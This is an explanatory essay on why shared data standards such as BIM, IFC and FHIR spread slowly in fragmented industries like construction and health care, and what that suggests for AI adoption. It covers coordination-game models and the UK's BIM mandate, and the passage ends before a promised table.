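# Why shared information standards stall in fragmented industries, and what that implies for the spread of AI

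## What is an integrated information standard, and what makes an industry fragmented?

An integrated information standard is an agreed format and set of procedures that lets separate organisations create, exchange and reuse the same data. Construction firms and health care providers have worked on such standards for decades, but in both industries they have spread more slowly than their sponsors expected. This record matters for AI because some, but not all, uses of AI also need many firms to change how they work together.

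The details of a single door in an office building may be entered four times. The architect specifies the door's size, its fire rating, the way it opens and its lock. The contractor's estimator copies those details from the drawings into a spreadsheet to price them, and the supplier types them again into its own production system. When the building opens, the owner receives a folder of documents, and the maintenance team types the details in a fourth time so that it knows which hinge to order in six years. Every copy takes time, and a mistake in one can be carried into the next. If the estimator enters a fire rating of 30 minutes instead of 60, the contractor prices the wrong door, the supplier makes it and the fitters hang it.

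*Interoperability* is the ability of different organisations' systems to exchange data and use it without manual re-entry. If their systems were interoperable, the architect would enter the fire rating once and everyone else would read it.

### The layers of a standard

To achieve this, the people involved with the door have to agree on several things. The most obvious is a file format, because the contractor's program has to open the file that the architect's program saved and find the doors in it.

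They also need to mean the same thing by the same words. "Width" can be the width of the door leaf, of the frame, or of the clear gap that a wheelchair can pass through, and these differ by several centimetres. The parties need to agree on procedures, including when the architect must supply the fire rating, who checks it, and which version counts if the architect changes the door after the contractor has priced it. Finally, their contracts need to settle beforehand who pays if the model gives the wrong width and the supplier makes two hundred doors that do not fit. They also need to settle whether the contractor may rely on the model or only on the signed drawings, and who pays for entering data that only the owner will use.

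Agreeing on a file format does not settle the other parts of a standard, because each part needs agreement from different people, who give up different things. A few software developers can agree on a format and test it by checking whether files open. But a file can open with the fire rating blank, or with the leaf width in the field where the supplier expects the frame width, and no error message will appear. Shared meaning requires whole trades to change how they use terms. New procedures change when people do their work, so an owner who wants complete door data at the end of a project needs somebody to enter it months earlier, often for no extra fee. Contracts move risk from one firm to another, so a firm can accept the format and still refuse a clause that increases its risk.

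The construction industry tries to cover all of this with building information modelling (BIM), which means managing a building's information in shared digital models and data through design, construction and use. In a BIM model, the door is an object with properties attached, rather than the few lines and an arc that represent it on a drawing. Since 1994, an industry consortium has been developing IFC (Industry Foundation Classes), the open format for exchanging these models (Laakso and Kiviniemi, *The IFC Standard*, 2012).

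buildingSMART, the body that maintains IFC, publishes a schema (a description of which kinds of object exist and how they relate), a set of standard property definitions, and separate ways of writing the data to a file. Dublin Core's catalogue entry, *Industry Foundation Classes*, lists STEP, XML, RDF and JSON versions of the schema. The current edition also covers bridges, roads, railways, waterways and ports, according to the summary in ANSI's *ISO 16739-1:2024*. IFC still leaves a lot open. For instance, it has a standard property for a door's fire rating but leaves the classification to national rules, so one valid file may contain "FD60" and another "EI 60".

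buildingSMART has other standards for what lies beyond the schema. CIC, Hong Kong's Construction Industry Council, lists a method for describing work processes and the data they need, specifications for particular exchanges, a protocol for sending comments about a model, and a dictionary of terms. The main standard for procedures and responsibilities, though, is ISO 19650, an international series whose first parts came out in 2018. Under ISO 19650 the client sets out what information it needs and when, each firm in the team commits to supplying its share, and files pass through agreed stages of checking in a common store. A team can follow ISO 19650 without ever opening an IFC file, and it can exchange IFC files without following ISO 19650.

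In health care, the equivalent of the building model is the electronic health record (EHR), a hospital's or doctor's digital system for patient records. HL7 (Health Level Seven) is a standards body and also the name of its family of message formats, which hospital systems use to tell each other about events such as an admission or a laboratory result. FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources) is HL7's newer standard. It breaks a record into small units, such as a patient's details, a prescription or a test result, which other programs can request over the web.

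The American experience shows that the technical layer of these standards can be far ahead of the legal layer. By the end of 2022, more than 95% of certified health software developers had met a federal deadline to supply their customers with standard data interfaces, according to Anthony's *Health IT Developers Certify to Cures Update*, written for the federal health IT office. The country still lacked a single set of terms on which organizations with no existing relationship could use them. Congress had called for a common agreement among health information networks in 2016. The result was TEFCA (the Trusted Exchange Framework and Common Agreement), a government-backed network of networks. Its first version appeared in January 2022 and it went live in December 2023, according to ASTP/ONC's *Data Liquidity, Affordability, and Access* (2026), a fact sheet from the same office.

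Much of TEFCA has little to do with software. It sets out who may join, who oversees the networks, and six purposes for which a member may request records, including treatment, payment and public health. One agreement replaces the several that a hospital might otherwise sign with different networks. TEFCA also has technical requirements, so the legal terms took up only part of the seven years between the law and the launch. But FHIR alone would not have supplied any of those terms.

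### What makes an industry fragmented

In a fragmented industry, many independent firms make the product and none can set the others' working methods. People apply the word loosely to almost any industry they find slow, so it helps to tie it to features anyone can check: the number and size of firms, whether teams stay together from one job to the next, how many separate contracts connect the firms, and how many competing software products they use.

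Construction is an extreme case of fragmentation in the number and size of its firms. Britain's statistics office, the ONS, counted 370,770 registered construction firms in Great Britain in the third quarter of 2024. A year later there were 376,518, with 1.5 million employees, or about four each, according to the ONS main points reprinted by Dandy Booksellers (2026). That count misses many sole traders. The Department for Business and Trade's *Business population estimates for the UK and regions 2025* (2025), which includes unregistered businesses, estimates that UK construction has 885,000 small and medium-sized firms, more than any other sector. ONS figures for the third quarter of 2026, reproduced by the cost-data company BCIS, imply that about 36% of the construction workforce is self-employed, so a standard for this industry has to work for one-person businesses.

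The American figures look similar at first, as do those for American health care. The table gives 2022 census counts from the U.S. Small Business Administration's *2025 Small Business Profile* (2025).

| | Construction | Health care and social assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Firms without employees | 2,875,590 | 2,256,042 |
| Firms with 1–19 employees | 718,831 | 593,927 |
| Firms with 20–499 employees | 62,361 | 95,515 |
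| Share of the industry's employees who work in firms with fewer than 500 | 80.7% | 43.7% |

The health care column includes child care and other social services, so it overstates the number of medical firms. The last row is more informative. Four in five American construction employees work for a firm with fewer than 500 staff, while most health care employees work for a larger organisation, which can at least impose one way of working internally.

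Hospitals are the clearest example of a fragmented industry. The American Hospital Association's *Fast Facts on U.S. Hospitals, 2026* (2026), an unofficial industry count, puts the number of U.S. hospitals at 6,100. Of the 5,121 that are community hospitals, 3,567 belong to a larger system and 1,554 are independent. No system is big enough to set the rules for the others. The largest has 157 hospitals, under 3% of the total, and 219 systems have five or fewer, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nearly 70% of hospitals now belong to a health system*.

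The numbers are much larger outside hospitals. Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, pays clinicians for about 9,000 types of service in doctors' offices, hospitals, skilled nursing facilities and other settings, according to *Physician and other health professional services* (2026) by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare. Under its fee schedule for clinicians, Medicare pays 1.4 million of them for 1.1 billion services to 27.5 million patients, according to *MedPAC December 2025 Public Meeting Summary* (2025) by HFMA, an association of health care finance managers. That is 40 services per patient. Many are small items such as a blood test, but each produces data that another clinician may need.

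Official statistics count firms and workers, not teams, so there is no comparable number for how often teams change. In construction, an owner hires an architect and a contractor, the contractor hires subcontractors, some of them hire others, and the group breaks up when the building is finished. If the architect and the door supplier worked out how to exchange data, they have to do it again with different partners on the next job. Health care has a milder version of this. A patient's surgeon, family doctor, pharmacist and nursing home form a sort of team around that patient, and often have no contract with one another. But the same local hospital and family doctors will work together again on later patients, so they have time to benefit from any arrangement they make. In this respect, construction looks more fragmented than health care.

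Competing software is easier to count in American health care, because hospitals and clinicians tell the government which products they use. *Hospital Certified Health IT Developers* (2026), a federal data page, lists 88 developers among the 4,058 hospitals that reported for 2024. ONC's *Certified Health IT Developers Reported by Clinicians Reporting for Promoting Interoperability* (2025) lists 193 among 240,207 clinicians for 2023. These counts exaggerate the number of rival record systems, because the clinicians' list includes makers of add-ons for electronic prescribing or for logging in. Still, only about 48% of the hospitals and 62% of the clinicians reported a product from Epic, the largest developer, and about a quarter of the hospitals reported one from Oracle Health.

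The evidence on software in construction is weaker. *Adoption drivers and barriers of Building Information Modelling (BIM) in Europe* (Burgess, Wilson and Van Fan) combines a market survey, a literature review and 41 interviews with architects, consultants and builders in 11 countries. It finds that mainly larger firms use BIM, and lists the barriers as including interoperability problems, fragmentation, and incentives that are split because costs and benefits fall to different parties. Such interviews can establish which obstacles people in the trade run into, but not how much each one slows adoption.

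### Owning, exchanging and changing work

Reports on the spread of BIM or EHRs often give a single percentage, and a lot depends on what it is a percentage of.

Software ownership is the easiest thing to count. The trade magazine Healthcare Innovation reported that more than 99% of American acute care hospitals outside the federal system had a certified EHR by 2024. That figure does not measure whether a doctor in one hospital can see what a doctor in another wrote last week.

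Whether organisations exchange data is a separate measure, and it is easy to misread. If one hospital sends a scanned letter over a secure network and a clerk at the other end types the contents into a different system, the two hospitals have exchanged data but are not interoperable in the sense above. Counts of documents sent will include such letters unless someone excludes them.

A further question is whether anyone works differently because of the data. A doctor might cancel a second scan because the first is already on the screen. A door supplier might cut doors straight from the model, and the estimator might stop retyping the schedule. Most of the savings that sponsors promise come from changes like these, which are the hardest to measure because a researcher has to know both what people did and what they would otherwise have done. People can also exchange data without changing how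 they work. A contractor may receive a full model because the contract requires one, file it, and go on working from the drawings. Researchers who study organisations call this *decoupling*, which means adopting a rule on paper without fully following it in practice.

A *stand-alone tool* avoids most of this trouble because it benefits a person or firm whatever others do. An architect who buys better drawing software, for example, draws faster from the first week, even if every other firm on the job still uses paper. A *coordination-heavy technology* is one whose benefit to one user depends on other organisations adopting it and changing their work too. Such a technology often needs a *critical mass*, a share of users large enough that joining becomes worthwhile for the rest and adoption sustains itself.

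The distinction between stand-alone and coordination-heavy technology applies to uses more than to products. BIM software is a stand-alone tool when an architect uses it to produce drawings faster, but it becomes coordination-heavy when the owner wants door data at handover. A hospital can replace its paper charts with an EHR whether or not the hospital across town has one. AI also has both kinds of use. A chatbot can draft the architect's letters without anyone else's cooperation, while an AI system that orders the doors needs usable data from the architect and a supplier willing to take its orders.

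*Adoption* is one user's decision to use a technology, while *diffusion* is its spread through an economy, including the changes in work that make it profitable. Economists call the spending on training, reorganisation and new processes that a technology needs before it raises output *complementary investment*, and it can easily exceed the price of the software. A firm can make that investment by itself and collect the return if the tool is stand-alone, but the return on a coordination-heavy tool depends on the firm's partners. A door supplier that trains its staff to work from IFC models gains nothing from the training on a job where the architect sends a PDF.

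## Why can a standard that would benefit everyone fail to spread?

Suppose 100 firms regularly work with one another, and each is deciding whether to adopt a shared data standard. Using the standard costs a firm £20,000 a year in software, training and staff time. It saves the firm £50,000 a year in retyping and mistakes if all its partners use it too, or £25,000 if half of them do. If all 100 firms adopt, each is £30,000 a year better off. But a firm that adopts alone loses £20,000 a year, so no firm wants to go first. These figures are invented, but the problem is general.

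### The adoption game

Economists call this a coordination game. A firm that adopts the standard pays a cost *c* and gains *b* × *s*, where *b* is the benefit if all its partners have adopted and *s* is the share that have. It comes out ahead when *s* is greater than *c*/*b*, which in the example is 20,000/50,000, or 40%.

The game has two stable outcomes, one where nobody adopts and one where everybody does. At exactly 40% adoption a firm is indifferent, but any change in the share reinforces itself. If the share rises to 45%, a firm outside can gain £22,500 for £20,000, so it joins, which makes joining more attractive to the next firm. If the share falls to 35%, users get only £17,500 for their £20,000 and start to drop out. The critical mass is therefore *c*/*b*. If *c* is larger than *b*, no critical mass exists and the firm is right to stay out.

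Firms have different costs and benefits, so adoption can also stall partway. If 20% of firms would adopt regardless of what others did, but the next most willing firm would adopt only if 35% of its partners already had, adoption stops at about 20%.

Whether a standard spreads depends largely on whether firms expect each other to adopt it. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) models markets in which a product is worth more to each buyer the more people use it. In this model, the same costs and tastes can support several outcomes, because buyers will pay more for a product they expect to dominate, and it then does dominate. A standard's failure to spread is therefore poor evidence that the standard was bad.

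A standard that would benefit every firm can fail to spread when firms are unsure of one another's preferences. Each may be willing to follow but not to lead, so none moves. Farrell and Saloner (1985) call this "excess inertia" in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*. They show that an industry does not get trapped in an inferior standard if its firms all want the same thing and know it. Suppose ten such firms decide in turn. The last will adopt if the other nine have. The ninth can work this out, so it adopts if the first eight have, and the same reasoning applies back to the first firm, which adopts because it knows the rest will follow. If the firms are unsure of one another's preferences, the first firm can't be certain of this and may not adopt.

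A gradual changeover makes going first even less attractive. In *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986), early adopters bear a disproportionate share of the burden of being incompatible with everyone who has not yet switched. For example, an architect who switches to models early must keep producing drawings for partners who have not. An industry can also switch too readily, because newcomers may adopt a new standard without considering the harm to users stranded on the old one, so slow adoption is not always a failure.

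Shops in India provide the best test of these ideas. On 8 November 2016 the Indian government voided the two largest banknotes without warning. They made up 86.4% of the cash in circulation, and cash stayed scarce until about January 2017. In *Shocks and Technology Adoption*, Crouzet, Gupta and Mezzanotti (2023) used the shortage to study how retailers adopted the country's leading digital wallet, a phone app through which customers pay. Retailers needed only a bank account and a mobile phone to join and paid no usage fees, so cost can explain little of their hesitation before the shortage.

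The researchers compared districts that depended to different degrees on the bank branches that distribute new notes. Where cash ran shorter, more retailers joined, and new ones kept joining at a faster rate after the cash came back. Critical mass predicts this continued growth, unlike a one-off response to a shortage. Districts close to cities where the wallet was already common responded more strongly. In their estimated model, adoption would have been 45% lower if retailers had gained nothing from one another's adoption.

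In the model, a cash shortage about half as severe as the actual one, but twice as slow to fade, would have raised long-run adoption by about 20% and left smaller differences between districts. The effect of a short push can last where there is already a core of users, but elsewhere it tends to fade. The shortage did serious economic harm, so this result is not a recommendation to void banknotes. Digital wallets are also unusually easy to adopt. A construction firm adopting a shared standard has to retrain staff and change its procedures, so two months of pressure would probably achieve much less there.

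Firms respond more to adoption among their own partners than to the industry average. Crouzet, Ghosh and colleagues report in *Demographics and Technology Diffusion* that Indian businesses with younger customers had stronger reasons to accept mobile payments. National adoption can therefore be well below critical mass while some local groups of firms are already above it.

Other payment systems show the same pattern of waiting, and they too have spread in some countries and stalled in others. *Strategic Complementarities in a Dynamic Model of Technology Adoption* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2023) studies SINPE Móvil, a payment app developed by Costa Rica's central bank. In its model, people hold back until others have joined, and the best subsidy leads everyone to adopt. *Drivers of Digital Payment Adoption* (Argente, Gonzalez Alvarez and colleagues) finds that SINPE Móvil and Brazil's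 Pix reached nearly all income groups within five years, while Mexico's CoDi stayed little used, mostly by people on high incomes. It attributes the first two systems' success to low costs, strong network effects, coordination among providers and early publicity. The three countries differ in too many ways for the comparison to show how much each factor mattered.

If reaching critical mass is the only obstacle, a subsidy can be temporary. In the example with 100 firms, a sponsor that covers the full cost for 41 of them for one year spends £820,000. The rest then have a reason to join, and the industry gains £3 million a year. A mandate can work similarly if firms believe that their partners will comply. A sponsor could also promise to refund early adopters if too few others follow, which costs nothing if enough do. If critical mass was the obstacle, adoption should speed up past some level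 and continue after the subsidy or mandate ends. If adoption falls back as soon as the money stops, either the subsidy was too small or there is another obstacle.

### When every member of the team has to be capable

In the adoption game, a firm benefits from each partner that joins. But some benefits, such as a complete model of the building at handover, arrive only if the whole team takes part.

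Suppose that 70% of firms can work to the standard and that a project needs ten firms drawn at random. The chance that all ten are capable is 0.7^10, or about 3%. If 90% of firms are capable, the chance is about 35%, and at 99% it is about 90%. An industry can therefore report 70% adoption while only about 3% of its projects use the standard throughout.

This also raises the critical mass. A firm on such a team gains only if all nine of its partners are capable, so its expected gain is *b* × *s*^9 instead of *b* × *s*. With the same £20,000 cost and £50,000 benefit, joining pays only if more than 90% of firms are capable, instead of 40%.

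The 3% figure depends on two assumptions, and both can fail. One is that a single incapable firm spoils the whole benefit, but partial teams often get partial benefits. For example, getting the door data right needs only the architect, the contractor, the supplier and the owner, and the chance that all four are capable is 0.7^4, or 24%.

The other assumption is that teams form at random. If capable firms worked only with one another, 70 capable firms out of 100 could form seven complete teams, and 70% of projects would have only capable firms. Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993) gives a good economic reason to expect some sorting of this kind. It analyses production in which a mistake in any one task can ruin the product. In its model, firms match workers of similar skill, because a reliable worker is worth more where everyone else is reliable.

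The same arithmetic applies to firms on a project. If nine partners each do their part correctly 99% of the time, replacing a tenth partner who is 70% reliable with one who is 99% reliable raises the project's chance of success by about 26 percentage points. If the nine are only 70% reliable, the same replacement adds about one point, so the first team can afford to pay far more for the better firm.

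Sorting works less well when buyers cannot tell which firms are capable. Kremer shows that matching is then imperfect and people invest too little in skill, because part of the return goes to the people they work with. He also finds that an industry or country can settle at a low or a high level of skill, much as firms in the adoption game settle at low or high adoption. A construction client who picks the lowest bid for each trade may get a nearly random mix of firms. Certification would help by showing which firms are capable, and a large buyer could insist on capable firms throughout the team. Measuring sorting requires data on projects as well as firms, because when 70% of firms have adopted, the share of projects on which every firm has adopted could be anywhere from 3% to 70%.

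### Counting the links

Even capable firms need a way to connect their systems. If 20 systems all need to exchange data with one another, building a separate link for each pair takes 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 links. Connecting each system to a common standard takes 20. A developer that changes its system may have to repair 19 links without the standard, but only one with it. Adding a twenty-first system takes 20 new links without the standard and one with it.

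A standard saves many links, but only when many systems use it. Two systems need one direct link, or two links if they go through a standard. With three systems, the count is three either way. So two firms that already work together do better to link their systems directly, and once they have, they gain less from the standard. An industry can build up most of the 190 links this way, because each one makes sense at the time.

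These links are *converters*, programs that translate between systems. They can compete with the standard and also make up for the lack of one, because a firm can build a converter without waiting for the whole industry. But a converter cannot supply data that the sender never entered, and if the sender's data is ambiguous, the converted data will be too. A dominant vendor can also solve the problem, since firms that all use its system need no links.

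### Costs for one firm, gains for another

Often a firm would lose money by adopting a standard, however many others do. Suppose an architect spends £6,000 entering data that maintenance staff will need, and this saves the owner £20,000 over the building's life. The project as a whole gains £14,000, but the architect loses £6,000 even if every other firm in the country adopts the standard.

Katz and Shapiro modelled producers deciding whether to make their products compatible, but the same logic applies to shared standards. If a standard needs everyone's consent and the parties cannot pay each other, it goes ahead only if each party's gain exceeds its cost. If they can pay each other, the total gain only has to exceed the total cost. In the building example, the owner could pay the architect £10,000 and both would be better off.

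The owner may still not pay if, for example, they are a developer who plans to sell the building in two years and so will not get most of the savings. Where several parties benefit, each may wait for another to pay, which economists call free riding.

To find out whether split incentives are the obstacle, researchers would have to record each firm's costs and savings separately, because a project can save money overall while some firms lose it. They could also study organisations on both sides of the transaction, such as an owner that designs and maintains its own buildings. If these organisations adopt the standard no sooner than others, the cause probably lies elsewhere. The remedy for split incentives is to pay the firm that does the extra work, through its contract with the owner or through a subsidy. A dominant buyer can write the payment into all its contracts. The payment has to continue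 as long as the extra work does, unlike a subsidy that gets an industry past critical mass.

### Data that keeps customers

A vendor can lose a hospital's business more easily if the hospital can easily move its records to another vendor's system, so the vendor has a reason to make moving them hard. A hospital may also have a reason to make its records hard to move if patients would otherwise go to a rival. Economists call this *lock-in*.

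Katz and Shapiro found that firms with large networks or strong reputations tend to oppose compatibility even when it would benefit society, while firms with small networks tend to favour it. Suppose a common standard would raise a small vendor's profits by £8 million and cut a large vendor's by £3 million, before the £1 million each would spend to adopt it. Together they would gain £3 million, but the large vendor would lose £4 million and so would veto the standard. If the small vendor paid the large one £5 million, both would gain.

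Payments between vendors do not always get a standard adopted. Customers get some of the benefit of compatibility, and vendors cannot charge them for all of it. Vendors may therefore lose money overall on a standard whose benefits to society exceed its costs, and then no deal among them will produce it. This is the strongest economic case for a mandate, such as the American law that now prohibits *information blocking*. But Katz and Shapiro also point out that a firm that cannot profit from the size of its network may not invest in building it.

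A firm can get around a rival's veto by building a converter on its own. In the 1960s Honeywell developed a program that let its mainframe computers run software written for IBM machines. Patent and copyright law partly determine whether a firm may do this, and the larger firm may go to court to stop it. Two firms of equal size build too few converters, because the builder pays the whole cost while its rival shares the benefit. A small firm may build a converter that costs more than it is worth to society, because part of the firm's gain is customers taken from the larger firm.

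If a hospital readily sends records to a clinic 200 miles away but is reluctant to send them to its competitor across town, the obstacle is probably lock-in rather than technology. High charges for exporting data are another sign of lock-in. Moving everyone to one dominant vendor would let them exchange data, but it would also make that vendor harder to leave.

### Unclear liability

If a contract does not settle who pays for mistakes in a building model, the architect has to guess what sharing it might cost. For example, a 1% chance of a £500,000 claim on each project works out at an average of £5,000 a project. A small practice may give that risk more weight, because one such claim could close the business. Sending a PDF with a disclaimer looks safer, even if the contractor then has to retype everything.

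Receiving data can also create worries about liability. A doctor who accepts a 400-page record from another hospital may wonder whether a court would expect her to have read the warning on page 312.

Firms may cite liability as their reason for not sharing information when the real reason is cost or competition, so their interview answers are weak evidence. Better evidence would be that the same firm, using the same software, shares more under some contracts than others. For example, an architect might send the full model to a client whose contract limits the architect's liability, but only signed drawings to a client whose contract doesn't mention liability.

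The remedy is to settle the question in advance, through legislation or standard terms written by a dominant buyer or an industry body. A subsidy is a poor remedy because nobody knows how large it would need to be. A converter may make things worse by adding another possible source of error.

### Teams that break up

If two firms spend £8,000 to agree on terms for exchanging data and to test their files, and this saves them £3,000 on each job, they recover the money on their third job together, but in construction they may not work together a second time.

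Dubois and Gadde (2001) explain why in *The Construction Industry as a Loosely Coupled System*. Firms depend on each other closely within a project, where a delay by one trade can hold up the next, but they hardly adapt to one another outside it. Even when the same team works together again, the firms' roles may have changed. Clients also award work by competitive tender, which discourages firms from adapting to particular partners.

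Building sites are unpredictable, and loose ties let firms adjust locally and absorb delays, so Dubois and Gadde do not see the arrangement as simply bad management. It helps firms finish individual projects but hampers learning, because a crew may solve a problem well and then disband without passing its solution on to the next site.

According to their analysis, construction already relies on shared rules, including building codes, standard contracts and a common idea of what a plumber or a general contractor does. People who have never met can build a house together because they all know these rules. Temporary teams can therefore work to a standard once everybody knows it, but two firms have little reason to learn a new one for a single job.

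Dubois and Gadde drew on earlier research and on a study of one house-building project and its links to others. This evidence is enough to describe the mechanism but not to show how much it slows adoption. *Achieving the unlikely*, a case study of a contractor that developed a new technology, partly supports and partly contradicts their account. It suggests that innovation is possible in a loosely coupled industry.

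A direct test would compare the same firms on their first, second and third jobs together. If errors and costs fall with each job, and rise again when a firm changes partners, temporary teams are part of the problem. The natural remedy would then be a buyer with enough work to keep a team together for several projects. Training subsidies would help less if much of what people learn is about particular partners, since that knowledge loses its value when the team breaks up.

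### Slow bargaining over the standard itself

Firms have to agree on a standard before anyone can adopt it. Most standards bodies work by consensus, so firms that dislike a proposal can delay it. They often have reason to, because a firm whose own technology becomes the standard avoids the cost of redesigning its products and may collect licence fees.

*Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2010) measured how private-sector participation slowed standard-setting at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the standards the internet runs on. The IETF also publishes documents that it does not endorse as standards. These go through the same publication process, but firms have much less reason to fight over them, so they provide a baseline for how long routine publication takes. Compared with that baseline, each extra percentage point of private-sector participation in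 a committee added 7.8 days to a standard between 1993 and 2003, as the internet became commercial. Participation rose by 30 points during the 1990s, which implies a delay of about eight months for a typical standard.

Some of this delay can be useful, because proposals improve while the committee argues. In Simcoe's model, the delay becomes excessive when winning brings private benefits and the winners have no easy way to compensate the losers. Many standards bodies restrict cash payments, often for fear of breaking competition law, but members can still offer technical compromises or generous licences.

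IETF standards have since become even slower to produce. The average time from an IETF document's first draft to its publication rose from 469 days in 2001 to 1,170 in 2020, according to *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment* (McQuistin, Karan and colleagues, 2021). The later documents went through more drafts, referred to more earlier documents and placed more requirements on implementers, so bargaining may not be the main reason for the slowdown.

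If slow bargaining is holding up standards, then among equally complicated standards, delays should be longer where firms have more money at stake. A government or a dominant buyer can shorten the process by setting a deadline, and competition authorities can help by permitting compensation. A dominant vendor can skip the committee and publish its own format, but its rivals then have to worry about lock-in.

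Even so, 1,170 days is a little over three years, and the construction industry has been working on IFC since 1994. Slow committees can delay a standard's publication, but they cannot explain why firms leave a published standard unused for decades. IETF standards are also voluntary, and McQuistin and colleagues note that many never come into wide use.

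## What happened when the UK required building information modelling?

The adoption game suggests that when no firm wants to go first, a buyer too big to ignore can get its suppliers to adopt by requiring it. The British government tried this with BIM. It announced the requirement in 2011, and from April 2016 central departments applied it to the projects they procured. Use of BIM rose quickly and then levelled off at about 70% in the main industry survey, but far fewer people followed the standards the government had in mind.

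### The rule and what it required

The plan came from a working group of construction firms, clients and software suppliers that government departments had backed since 2010. The BIM Industry Working Group's *Building Information Modelling (BIM) Working Party Strategy Paper* (2011) proposed a "push" of standards, guides and training to make BIM easier for suppliers, and a "pull" from government clients, who would all specify the same data at the same points in a project and then use it. The group warned that suppliers "will only provide that which is asked for", so clients had to be precise.

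An earlier report had advised the government to require BIM only on central projects worth more than £50 million. The working group wanted all projects to reach what it called Level 2 within five years. At Level 2, each discipline builds its own model, and the team combines the models and exchanges data in agreed ways. The group estimated that running the programme would cost about £4 million, not counting what firms would spend on software and training.

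In May 2011 the Cabinet Office adopted the idea in its construction strategy, part of a drive to cut the cost of public building by 15 to 20%. The strategy required government clients to use at least collaborative BIM, with all project information in electronic form, by 2016, according to the Global BIM Network's *Public Leadership*. From 4 April 2016, central departments required bidders to demonstrate BIM Level 2. Bew (2016), in *BIM Task Group*, called this "an internationally unparalleled achievement".

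In the office door example, the rule required the owner to decide before the tender which facts about doors it would need, and to list them in a document called the employer's information requirements (EIR). Bidders replied with an execution plan that explained how they would supply the data. During the project, the team had to exchange files through one shared store, the common data environment. The contractor gave the owner the door's details in COBie, a spreadsheet format for data about a building's rooms and equipment. The team would normally deliver COBie data at least four times, starting at the end of the brief and finishing at handover.

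Two British standards contained most of these procedures. PAS 1192-2 covered design and construction, and PAS 1192-3 covered the years in which the owner runs the building. A contract addendum covered liability for the models, and a classification system, Uniclass, gave everyone the same names for things. Adams's *CPD*, a training guide from the software company Autodesk, lists eight such components. So the government tried to supply every layer of an integrated information standard, including the legal one.

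The requirement also passed down the supply chain. A main contractor had to convince the government client that it was ready for BIM, and each subcontractor had to convince the firm above it. The requirement did not cover projects for local councils or private developers, so firms could carry on as before on those projects.

In 2018 the British approach became an international standard, ISO 19650, "with very little change to the content", according to *BIM is going international* by BSI, Britain's national standards body. In 2021 the government's Infrastructure and Projects Authority issued a new information management mandate, which dealt almost entirely with clients. They had to define what information they needed for their organisation, their buildings and each contract, and have a system to receive, check and store it, according to Construction Management's *Updated information management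 mandate launched*. BSI's *A new UK information management mandate* mentions an argument that the original rule had lost force once the 2016 deadline passed.

Public clients were to follow the new mandate as part of the Construction Playbook, the government's procurement guidance. Under the Playbook a department can "comply or explain", so it may depart from the guidance if it gives reasons. The competition authority wants departments to comply without that option, and wants plans for monitoring compliance to be published, according to the Institution of Civil Engineers' *UK's updated Construction Playbook*. The latest step is an even softer initiative, launched by an industry council in November 2024, that invites organisations to sign up to shared principles and write their own mandates (Designing Buildings, *Information Management Initiative IMI*).

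### What the surveys measured

Most figures on British BIM use come from NBS (National Building Specification), a company that sells specification software and product data to the industry. In 2011, its first survey year, 13% of respondents used BIM, according to the trade magazine *Building*. NBS's *A third of the industry is still not clear on how to* (2017) gives the share as 54% in 2016 and 62% in 2017. In November 2025, NBS reported that seven in ten professionals used BIM and that the share had been largely stable since 2018.

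These figures describe survey respondents, not the construction industry as a whole. The 2025 figure comes from 559 design and construction professionals (NBS, *Digital Construction Report 2025*, 2025). Designing Buildings' *Digital Construction Report NBS* includes a breakdown by NBS's research manager of the 723 respondents to the previous survey, in 2023. Two-thirds were consultants, a group that includes architects and engineers, and 28% were outside the UK. BIM specialists made up 17% of the sample, and more than 90% of them used BIM. Leaving them out would lower the overall figure from 70% to about 65%. Among respondents in organisations with 15 or fewer staff, 56% used BIM. Plasterers and door fitters, who work in much smaller firms than that, hardly appear in the survey.

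Every year many non-users tell NBS that they plan to adopt BIM (almost a fifth of all respondents in 2023), but the total number of users stays the same. If the deadline had pushed the industry past critical mass, these people should have adopted BIM afterwards. For some of them, BIM probably doesn't pay, whether or not their partners use it. In 2017 Paul Newby, a director at an engineering services firm, questioned whether small subcontractors should spend 1 to 2% of turnover on BIM when only some of their projects needed it.

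Using BIM also does not mean following the standards. *How Do Projects Decouple from Coercive Pressures?*, a study of British construction projects, reports that only 35% of respondents to NBS's 2019 survey were implementing the standards behind Level 2. The survey had nearly 1,000 respondents (NBS, 2019). If 35% of firms followed the standards and firms teamed up at random, the four firms that need to get the door data right would all follow the standards on about 1.5% of projects. Real teams are not random, so the true figure is probably higher.

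People seem to give more positive answers when the question is less specific. In 2017, 75% of BIM users, or about 46% of all respondents, placed themselves at or above the level the government required. Two years later, 35% said they were implementing the standards. More recently, NBS found that almost one in three respondents described BIM as following ISO 19650. It reported this as a rise from one in five in 2023, but its research manager put the 2023 figure at 27%, so the rise may be small. The question also asked what BIM is, so the answers don't show how many respondents follow the standard themselves.

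Few of the more than 1,000 respondents to the 2017 survey, mainly architects, thought the government was enforcing its own rule. Clark reported in Building magazine that 51% said central departments were not enforcing the requirement and 9% said they were. More than a third were unclear about how to comply, and 72% thought clients did not understand the benefits of BIM. A year later, the share who said that departments were not enforcing it had risen to 62%.

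This is better evidence of the mandate's reputation than of its enforcement, since architects rarely see how departments check their contractors. Some respondents also complained that councils weren't requesting BIM, although the rule did not apply to councils. But reputation matters, since firms have less reason to comply if they doubt that their partners will. NBS's chief executive called the mandate "broadly" a success but wanted clearer enforcement.

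### Inside eight projects

None of these surveys checked the answers against a real project. For the decoupling study, which grew out of a Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Institutional pressures and decoupling in projects* (2021), researchers collected data between 2018 and 2020 on eight projects run by three client organisations. They interviewed 22 people for an hour each, observed meetings and read the documents that the standards required. They then worked out what the teams had done about each of 144 clauses and processes in PAS 1192-2 and PAS 1192-3, and sorted the responses into four types.

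*Non-implementation* means that a team did not carry out a clause at all, sometimes despite what was written in the project documents. On five projects, the client was supposed to provide the common data environment under the EIR, but in practice the client left this to the contractor.

In the study, a *violation* is any clause that a team carried out only in part, whether or not deliberately. For example, teams had a shared store for files but still emailed drawings to one another.

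*Assimilation* occurs when a team follows the wording of a clause but misses its purpose. Under PAS 1192-2, clients should request only enough information to answer a set of plain questions at each stage. One client followed this wording, but its questions were so broad that contractors still had to supply nearly everything.

*Accommodation* is full compliance, in which the team also changes its way of working so that the clause achieves its purpose.

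The study lists clauses for seven of the eight projects, and the table gives its counts.

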